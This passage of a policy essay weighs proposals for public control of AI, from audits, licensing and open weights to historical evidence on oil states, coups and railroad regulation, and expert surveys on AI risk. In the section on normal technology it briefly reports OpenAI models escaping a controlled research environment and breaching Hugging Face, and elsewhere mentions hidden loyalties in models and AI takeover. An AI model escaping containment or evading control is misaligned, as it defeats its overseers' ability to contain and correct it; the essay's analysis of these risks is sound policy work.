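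AI Now's programme for public control is more concrete than most. Independent bodies would test AI systems, with no exemption for developers of general-purpose models. Regulators could make companies delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and could stop the big cloud companies from investing in AI start-ups. Councils of people affected by a system would have a say in whether to use it at all. AI Now cites the Netherlands and Chile, where local activism led to a pause in data-centre construction, as evidence that organising works. Those cases are much weaker evidence that the public can influence how a frontier model behaves.

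This diagnosis also does not fit one kind of harm. If a small group used a freely available model to make a biological weapon, corporate dominance would not be the cause, and breaking up the largest AI companies would not have prevented it.

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that talk of superintelligence draws discussion away from democratic governance. In their view, people who focus on superintelligence treat a speculative technology as inevitable and ask how to align it, when citizens should be asking which AI systems they want and who should build them. They accept that long-term risks matter, but object to calculations in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically endless line of future generations, outweighs any violation of rights today. The 1% is also only an opinion,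 since nobody has observed how often such events occur.

Müller and Spielkamp are right about the probabilities, but the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Their better argument is that longtermists overlook a causal chain in which rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and countries that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. If so, even someone who cares only about survival should give priority to democratic accountability. But the chain is as speculative as the forecasts they criticise, as they partly concede by calling for empirical research.

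They also point to a gap in funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, 84 times the $4 million programme on power concentration, though the first figure is a running total and the second covers a single programme. The gap does not prove that one cause took money from the other. Researchers have also tested by experiment whether warnings about catastrophe draw public concern away from present harms.

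### Survival first

People who put preventing catastrophe first reply that the public must survive to control anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns this ordering into a draft treaty. Each member country would ban developing superintelligence within its borders, along with any work that materially advances towards it. Only members could own AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision, and they would prevent non-members from getting them.

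Such a treaty would take the largest decision in AI away from company executives, which would increase public control if the member governments answer to their citizens. It would also create supervisors with power over much of the world's computing, and somebody would have to hold them to account.

The argument from survival shows that extinction is worse than losing political power. But it doesn't show that any loss of public control is justified by a small reduction in the risk of extinction, which is what most actual policies offer.

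Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence also want the public to have a say. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) reports that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and with "strong public buy-in". Under these terms, the public could block superintelligence but could not approve it without scientific consensus.

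### Competition with China first

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, opposes any regulatory agency for AI, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks expects such an agency to make models wait for approval while China accepts no such constraint. If the delay let China take the lead, an autocracy would decide how the most powerful AI is used, and no electorate would have a say. *AI is not normal technology* likewise argues that the United States and the West must keep control over the direction of AI.

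The conclusion about regulation does not necessarily follow. In a statement for Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei said his main concern was militarily superior authoritarian governments, ahead of misuse and misalignment. He still wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and would keep America ahead by denying China advanced chips. He argues that China cannot build better models than the United States without American chips. That may still be true, but AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes a strong Chinese model, GLM-5, that Zhipu AI trained entirely on Huawei chips.

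Kahn objects to Sacks's position, arguing that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. RAND counts managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, alongside those for military power and economic adoption. A country that suffered fewer AI accidents would keep more of the benefits.

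Racing is also dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in the balance of power as a cause of war. A race could create fear of being overtaken and encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. The winner might gain a decisive advantage over all other states. The competition argument gives reasons to keep China out of that position, but does not address who would control an American president or company in it.

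### Restriction or diffusion

The sharpest conflict is over how to make AI safe. Some would restrict dangerous capabilities to a few trusted actors, while others would let them spread and strengthen society's defences. Sacks accused Amodei of believing that frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, and said he thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the argument for diffusion furthest. They call their thesis, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but think that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Institutions can act at many points between a new capability and its effects on society.

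In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain why trying to stop the spread, which they call non-proliferation, would concentrate power:

1. Nuclear non-proliferation could work because weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and its core techniques are widely known.
2. Rivals can therefore match a restricted model within months.
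3. To keep a restriction effective, a government has to extend it to open-weight models and even to paid access to closed ones.
4. That requires a licensing system in which officials have continuing authority over what people may release.
5. The next powerful digital technology will raise the same fears, so the authority becomes permanent and grows.

They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

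Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience to cyberattacks means paying people to report software flaws and testing the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. Resilience to biological attacks means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they don't require developers to get permission before publishing a model.

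Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government is not good at providing. They also accept some restriction, and consider testing before release a fairly modest intervention if it gives defenders time to prepare.

How useful that time is depends on the threat. The research group Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to AI Central. A software company can find and patch many flaws in four months, but biological defences take much longer to build. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, and he expects the defence to take years even in the best case. Four months is therefore too short to build biological defences from scratch. This is a reason to start on resilience now, as Kapoor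 and Narayanan want, but also not to assume that it will be ready in time. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and include China.

The view that AI is a normal technology is weaker when applied to misaligned AI. In a guide to their thesis, published after the release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. Kahn reports that OpenAI's models escaped a controlled research environment and breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. One escape does not prove that control is impossible, but OpenAI failed despite having more experience controlling AI than almost anyone.

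### One Western project or several

The most extreme restriction would merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024) compares this with letting several projects compete.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems, because regulation could slow that race anyway and competitors sometimes improve safety by examining one another's systems. A merger could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen America's lead, which would give it time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and it would be politically hard to stop a project created to beat China.

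The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract more determined attacks.

The effect on power is clearer. With no rival developers, fewer outsiders would have both the skill to detect a hidden loyalty in a model and a reason to expose it. The project would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, partly because the president could focus on one project instead of several. Designers could add checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. Such rules are easier to drop than competition between several companies, which have to compete to survive.

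Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that the question is very unclear. But the American restrictions of June 2026 showed that having several projects protects the public much better from a dominant company than from a dominant government.

### Open-weight models

The opposite extreme is to publish model weights for anyone to use. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed in July. It argues that open weights increase competition and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that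 a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

They also have money at stake, since open models create demand for chips and cloud services. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing their best work. Meta, long the company most associated with open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026.

Amodei replied for Anthropic that he had never wanted a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customer control. He rejected its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Developers cannot easily monitor an open model or keep its safeguards in place, so he wants tests before release to determine how dangerous each model is. Anthropic sells closed models, so this position also suits its business.

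Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers seriously but objects that restricting access leaves a handful of companies to govern frontier AI. His example is an Anthropic policy of June 2026. When the company's safeguards detected signs that someone was using the new Fable 5 model to train a competing system, they passed the request to an older model without telling the user, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Konwinski thinks the real fault was the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

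Open weights also give the public less than the name suggests. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, Landay writes that open weights let people run a model, but that people need true open source to trust and improve it. Running a large model also takes a lot of computing power, so publishing it helps a university or a rival company far more than it helps an ordinary voter.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which a model's demonstrated safety determines how openly its developer may release it. Developers' safety practices currently differ greatly, and no common standard exists for deciding when to publish an advanced model. The proposal is sensible, but the public would gain little if developers themselves set the release tiers and assigned models to them.

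### Five measures compared

The table compares five measures by their likely effects. Nobody has measured these effects, so the entries are judgements from how each measure works.

| Measure | Public control | Misuse | Misalignment | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Increase it if regulators or the public see the results | Reduce it by finding dangerous capabilities before release | Reduce it by checking what a model pursues | Slow it slightly, or more if there are too few auditors |
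| Licensing | Increases it if courts and legislators can review decisions; otherwise it mainly strengthens officials | Reduces it by blocking dangerous releases, though foreign developers may be out of reach | Reduces it if the tests can detect the problem | Slows it most, because each release needs approval |
| Restricted release | Reduces it, because a company or officials choose the users | Reduces it until others have a comparable model | Changes it little, because a model can misbehave before release | Slows adoption more than development |
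| Open weights | Take power from developers, but also prevent regulators from recalling a model | Increase it, because users can remove safeguards, though defenders gain too | Could go either way: more people can find faults, but nobody can withdraw a faulty model | Speed it up, because others can build on the model |
| Whistleblower protection | Increases it by bringing hidden facts to regulators and legislators | Reduces it somewhat, because staff can report skipped tests | Reduces it somewhat, because staff can report warning signs | Hardly changes it, because no release has to wait |

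The choice between restricted release and open weights depends partly on which risk a person puts first. Those most worried about misuse will usually want to keep a dangerous model from the public, while those who fear concentrated power will ask who chose the people allowed to use it. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an end date would make restricted release easier to accept without much weakening its protection against misuse.

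Licensing is harder to place in this debate. Amodei wants to model AI regulation on the agency that certifies aircraft. Under his plan, officials could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Sacks regards Anthropic's approach as regulatory capture, meaning that the company wants rules only it can easily meet. Amodei answers that Anthropic favours exemptions for smaller companies. Such exemptions would reduce the burden on competitors without limiting officials' discretion. The effect on speed is also complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that regulating models rather than their uses places the burden on developers and leaves users freer, which its advocates expect to help AI spread through the economy.

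Audits serve several aims at once. As 80,000 Hours points out, they make it harder for either people or AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives, so they help against both power grabs and AI takeover. Amodei wants outside testers to look for cyber and biological dangers as well. AI Now wants independent testing for different reasons, mainly that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for regulation set out the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Most of these do not exist yet, so a law could remove the states' powers years before federal audits were effective.

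Whistleblower protection requires fewer new institutions and delays nobody, so people with very different priorities can support it. 80,000 Hours recommends it because it makes conspiring harder for insiders and suppressing employees' concerns harder for executives. But it works only while companies have employees who know what is going on. If AI takes over most of the work inside an AI company, fewer people will be left to report anything.

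## Historical and economic evidence on why governments answer to citizens

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both rely on the historical premise that rulers share power because they need people's labour, taxes and consent. No country has ever run without its people's work, so the evidence has to come from places where rulers needed their people more or less than usual.

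### Why elites granted the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) present the best-known model of why governments answer to citizens in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* They try to explain why the rich minorities that ran nineteenth-century governments gave votes to people who would use them to raise taxes on the rich. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) later awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity.

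In the model, an elite sets taxes for a poor majority. In most years the poor can do nothing about it, but each year there is a probability q that a revolt would succeed, perhaps because of a war or a depression. A revolt would destroy some of the country's wealth and leave the elite with nothing. To prevent it, the elite can pay the poor or give them the vote, which lets them set taxes from then on.

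The trouble with paying is that the promise isn't credible. An elite that pays out of fear this year has no reason to pay next year if the danger has passed, and the poor know this. A simplified version of the equations shows how much difference it makes. Suppose people value a payment next year at 95% of the same payment today (β = 0.95). The vote brings a payment every year, so it is worth 1 ÷ (1 − β), or 20 payments today. Payments that come only in years when revolt is possible, starting with this one, are worth:

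(1 − β(1 − q)) ÷ (1 − β)

If q is 10%, that comes to 2.9 payments, and if q is 80%, 16.2. A one-off payment is worth 1. So if the poor thought a revolt was worth 10 payments, neither a one-off payment nor occasional ones would stop them, and the elite would have to give them the vote.

This means that a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote, because its constant threat makes rulers keep up the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a full democracy only in 1919.

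The historical evidence comes from four countries and is most detailed for Britain. Introducing electoral reform in 1831, the prime minister, Earl Grey, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, as the theory predicts, though the First World War was also a major cause.

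The 1867 act fits poorly with another explanation, that politicians extended the vote to win new supporters. The Conservatives who passed it increased the electorate by only 45% in the counties, where they were strong, and by 145% in the towns, and then lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson also doubt that Enlightenment ideals persuaded the elite, since those ideals had been circulating for decades. They make an exception for British women, who in their view won the vote mostly because attitudes changed. This is a large exception, because it means half the population gained political power without being able to threaten a revolution.

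*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which presents an economic model that builds on this work, cites broader evidence from Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the franchise across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of revolutionary threat. In the newer model, the elite redistributes just enough to prevent a revolt. If automation made revolts harder, the elite would redistribute less.

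A cruder inequality makes the same point. It is an illustration and not part of either model. Rulers concede when

p × L > R

where p is the chance that the excluded can impose a loss on them, L is the size of the loss, and R is the cost of sharing power. With L = 100 and R = 20, conceding pays at p = 0.3, because the expected loss is 30. At p = 0.1, the expected loss is only 10, so rulers do better to refuse.

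Suppose p is 0.3 because there is a 60% chance that people organise an uprising and a 50% chance that soldiers refuse to put it down. If automated weapons reduced the second figure to about 17%, p would fall to 0.1. Automating ordinary jobs would also lower p, since strikes don't threaten employers who don't need workers. But automation could also lower R. If AI made a country so rich that sharing power cost its rulers only 5, they would concede even at p = 0.1. This assumes that rulers care mostly about money, but many also want to stay in office.

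The larger gap is that this evidence concerns how people gain power, while citizens of democracies want to know whether they can keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, but in France new restrictions in 1850 disenfranchised 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed a year later.

Their reasoning about credibility does apply to AI. A government or company that promises workers an income after automation is in the same position as the elite that promises future payments. People who expect to lose their leverage should therefore prefer rights that are hard to revoke, and ask for them while they can still bargain.

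### Oil states

Oil gives a government money that does not depend on most of its people working, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of whether governments answer to citizens because they need their work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). They suggest that if owners of capital can produce wealth by renting AI workers, every industry could resemble oil extraction.

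The political scientist Michael Ross started the statistical debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He used 2,183 annual observations of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than otherwise expected. Exports of food and other farm products, whose production employs far more people, had no such effect.

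Tax appears to be part of the explanation. When Ross added the share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) also describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that supports this. A "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not.

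Ross's 2001 result has a serious weakness, which he disclosed in a footnote. Oil states differ from other states in many ways that a handful of controls can't capture. One remedy is to use fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that oil and mineral wealth led to authoritarian rule. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, they judged that eight might have been cursed and 19 blessed, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

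In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil made no consistent difference to democracy. After about 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison lacked a control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world did so much faster.

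They attribute the break to nationalisation. Foreign companies took much of the oil profits until governments seized the industry, and by one estimate the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. The effect is also modest. In their preferred version of the test, a large rise in oil income lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on where they placed the break.

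If the explanation is right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. AI profits currently go to companies, much as oil profits did before the 1970s, so the finding applies less to the power of AI companies than to a future state that owns AI or relies on taxing it for revenue. Many plans for sharing the wealth from AI would create such a state.

Scholars still disagree about whether the curse is general. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, cited in Ross's 2015 review, found a robust negative effect. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken a particular run of events in the Middle East and North Africa for a global pattern. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on the work of Thad Dunning. Dunning's explanation is that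 oil revenue reassures wealthy elites that a democracy will not need to seize their assets, which means that oil lowered R in the inequality.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy, which put it among the 16 most oil-reliant states in the world. Ross's model implies that oil harms democracy less in richer countries, which is consistent with Norway's experience. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oilfield worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points on a ten-point scale. With an average income of $8,000, the drop would be 0.16 points. His later review finds strong evidence that oil keeps dictatorships in place and only mixed evidence that it harms existing democracies. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll attribute the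 threats to democracy in Guyana, which has had a recent oil boom, to ethnic division and winner-take-all elections rather than oil.

The countries that lead in AI include rich democracies, so Norway is a better guide to their prospects than Saudi Arabia is. But the comparison is incomplete, because oil only reduced the Norwegian government's need for tax revenue, and Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army. Advanced AI could replace all three contributions at once. There is also some evidence of a milder effect within democracies, as seven studies of local government, two of them American, found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer.

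### Coups in rich democracies

Data on coups are another reason to think that established democracies are hard to overthrow. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts, of which about half succeeded. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas.

Wealth seems to strongly protect democracies from collapse. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices. In their data, 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level without collapsing, while 39 of the 69 poorer democracies fell.

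A record of no collapses in 736 years is impressive, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb it is still consistent with an annual risk of up to about 0.4%, or 18% over 50 years. The democracies in the sample also had armies and civil services staffed by people. Perhaps they survived because their citizens and soldiers believed in democracy, or perhaps because nobody could have run a rich economy against the will of its workforce. The data cannot separate these explanations, and AI would weaken only the constraint in the second, the need for a willing workforce.

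Democracies can also break down without a coup, and a count of successful coups misses these cases. In Venezuela, which was both an oil state and one of Latin America's older democracies, elected leaders dismantled competitive elections after 1999.

### How long it took to regulate the railroads

Late nineteenth-century American railroads are a precedent for private control of infrastructure that everyone needs. Many farmers could ship their crops on only one line, which might charge more for a short trip than for a longer one on the same track. Railroads gave secret rebates to big customers such as Standard Oil and free passes to politicians. Although farmers had little economic power over the railroads, they could vote.

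- In 1871 Illinois began to regulate railroad rates, and other Midwestern states followed.
- In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to regulate businesses of this kind.
- In 1886 the Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders.
- In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency, and required rates to be "reasonable and just".
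- In 1897 the Court held that the commission had no power to set rates.
- In 1906 the Hepburn Act gave it that power, along with access to the companies' accounts.

A federal regulator with real authority came 35 years after the first Illinois law. The regulator existed for the last 19 of those years but was weak, and some in the industry preferred it weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the commission, arguing that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision but did very little to supervise the railroads.

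The precedent shows that voters can bring a dominant industry under public control without threatening revolution. It also shows that workers can lose even when their labor is indispensable. In 1894 striking workers halted much of the rail traffic west of Chicago, and the government sent in troops, who obeyed their orders and helped break the strike.

For AI policy, the most useful comparison may be with federal pre-emption of state laws. The ruling of 1886 removed much of the states' authority over railroads. Congress created a federal commission within a year, but it took two decades to become effective. Overriding state AI laws too early could leave a similar gap, during which AI would change far more than railroads did. Even a strong agency can end up serving the industry it regulates. The commission later came to protect railroads and trucking companies from competition, and Congress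 abolished it in 1995.

### How much people's work still matters

The premise becomes a threat only if a government can lose most people's work and taxes without much harm to itself. The United States is a long way from that. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employee pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share for 2026 as a whole is on track to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. Broader measures that include the earnings of the self-employed are higher, which may be why Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at about 60%. Employees' share had been falling for decades before generative AI, so it is unclear how much of the latest fall is due to AI.

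The US government depends even more on its people for tax revenue. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, though some of the income tax comes from investment income. Several Gulf governments, by contrast, have at times received more than half of their revenue from oil.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little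 exposure. If AI were replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should also be rising quickly. In the United States, it grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its recent range.

These figures describe the present and could change quickly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) says AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, but cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably do doubles every seven months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that the outcome will depend partly on bottlenecks, such as the legal requirements for building a factory. Where bottlenecks are strong, people with the remaining scarce skills could capture most of the gains and would keep their bargaining power.

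*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that physical work may also take longer to automate than mental work. Governments would then still need soldiers and police officers after they had stopped needing many office workers, and those soldiers could still refuse orders. But governments could choose to automate their security forces first. Citizens could then lose much of their leverage while most of them still had jobs, and the loss would not show up in the labour share.

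## Surveys of what experts and the public put first

How citizens use the leverage they still have depends partly on what they want from AI policy. Experts on AI risk rank power concentration near the top of their concerns, roughly level with weapons and cyberattacks. Most Americans want binding safety rules for AI companies, but many trust neither party to handle AI. It is much less clear how many would change their vote over the issue.

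### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They invited 826 people who were listed in a database of conference attendees and authors or nominated by colleagues, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 40%, came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify.

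In September the experts gave ratings and reasons. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

The study divided AI risks into 24 categories, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), based on how bad they thought the harm would be over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

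Eighty experts rated "power centralization", the study's name for power concentration. It came fourth for severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
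| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

The 0.02-point difference between first and fourth place is too small to matter. The 18% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%.

The experts thought that pragmatic safeguards would reduce the chance of catastrophe from an AI race by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This is weak evidence that the problem is less tractable than others, because each expert had to imagine what the safeguards would be, and the study did not cover which ones would work.

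The 18% applies to a category the study called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which included rising inequality, so it is not the chance of a power grab alone. On the study's severity scale, a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, but an authoritarian takeover counted as "severe", one level lower, unless it was global or permanent. An expert who foresaw large financial losses could therefore have given the same answer as one who foresaw a worldwide dictatorship.

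The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are only loosely comparable because they are for far worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths. Exaggeration could also distort the order of the risks, because different specialists rated each risk and some groups may exaggerate more than others.

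### The experts' top concerns

The question about top concerns avoids that difficulty, because every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6%.

These percentages look low because there were many options. If everyone had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5% on average. Power centralization got nearly twice that, far more than chance would explain in a panel of this size.

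Its distance from first place is another matter. If the two choices are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is:

√((0.268 × 0.732 + 0.235 × 0.765) ÷ 272) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

That gives a 95% margin of about 7.3 points either way, which is larger than the 3.3-point gap. The 5.2-point gap between first place and the risks with 21.6% is also within the margin. The published percentages fit about 213 answers better than 272, which would make the margin slightly wider. The study therefore gives no good reason to say whether experts worry more about weapons or about concentrated power. It does show that they disagree, since more than three-quarters left power centralization out of their top three.

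The result also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Governance failure, loss of human agency, and disinformation and surveillance were separate options, and someone who worried mainly about democracy could reasonably have chosen any of them. Misuse was also split into weapons, fraud and dangerous capabilities. Either group might have ranked clearly first if its categories had been merged.

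### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how much responsibility each group had for addressing it. Across all the risks, they judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. They reached a consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. Saeri and colleagues reported a consensus only when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median.

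For most risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered members of the public affected by AI highly vulnerable but gave them little responsibility, because the public has little power to reduce the risks. Most safety regulation works this way; airline passengers, for example, do not inspect aircraft. The arrangement is more worrying for power concentration, because the developers and governments with the most responsibility are also the most likely to gain power, whereas airlines do not benefit from crashes.

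### Why a European panel gave a higher figure

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a smaller European study, asked experts which kinds of AI risk were most prominent for democratic societies. "Concentration of power to AI companies" came first with 55%, ahead of disinformation with 45% and discrimination with 41%. The safety and security of advanced AI systems got 23%.

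Only 22 people answered, so 55% is 12 people and 45% is 10. Each could choose up to three of eight options, so random choices would have given each option up to 37.5% on average. The European result of 55% is about one and a half times that baseline, while the 23.5% in the larger study is nearly twice that study's baseline. If 22 people chose at random, a given option would get 12 or more votes about 8% of the time.

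The wording of the question also favoured this answer. It asked about democratic societies, so experts were unlikely to think first of bioweapons, which are a threat under any form of government. The option named AI companies but not governments, so it covered only part of what people fear about concentrated power.

The panel's composition probably affected the result too. It had eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five EU policymakers and two people from industry, a mix that Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge may have produced more faith in formal regulation. The study was a "policy Delphi", a method that aims to draw out a range of views without pushing for agreement. The second round asked different questions and admitted new people, so nobody reconsidered the answers behind the 55% figure. The study came out in December 2025, but the experts answered in spring 2024,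 before most of the events that have shaped the present debate.

On a five-point scale, the study's experts gave new mechanisms for public participation, such as citizen panels, an average of 4.14 for desirability but only 2.82 for probability. Citizen participation came last when they ranked five priorities for AI governance, though the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14. The experts seem to want the public to have a say but to doubt that it will get one. One wrote that citizen participation matters, but that defining the governance mechanisms it would feed into matters even more.

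When people choose a top concern, they weigh how likely a harm seems, how bad it would be, and how much they care about it, so their choices can differ a lot from ratings of severity alone. In the larger study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but 20th for severity. A high ranking for power concentration is therefore better evidence of what the experts value than of how likely it is to happen.

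### Worrying about AI and wanting public control

Polls of the public often don't separate concern about AI from support for public control over it. Someone can fear AI but think the government would make it worse, or be enthusiastic about AI and still want a strong regulator.

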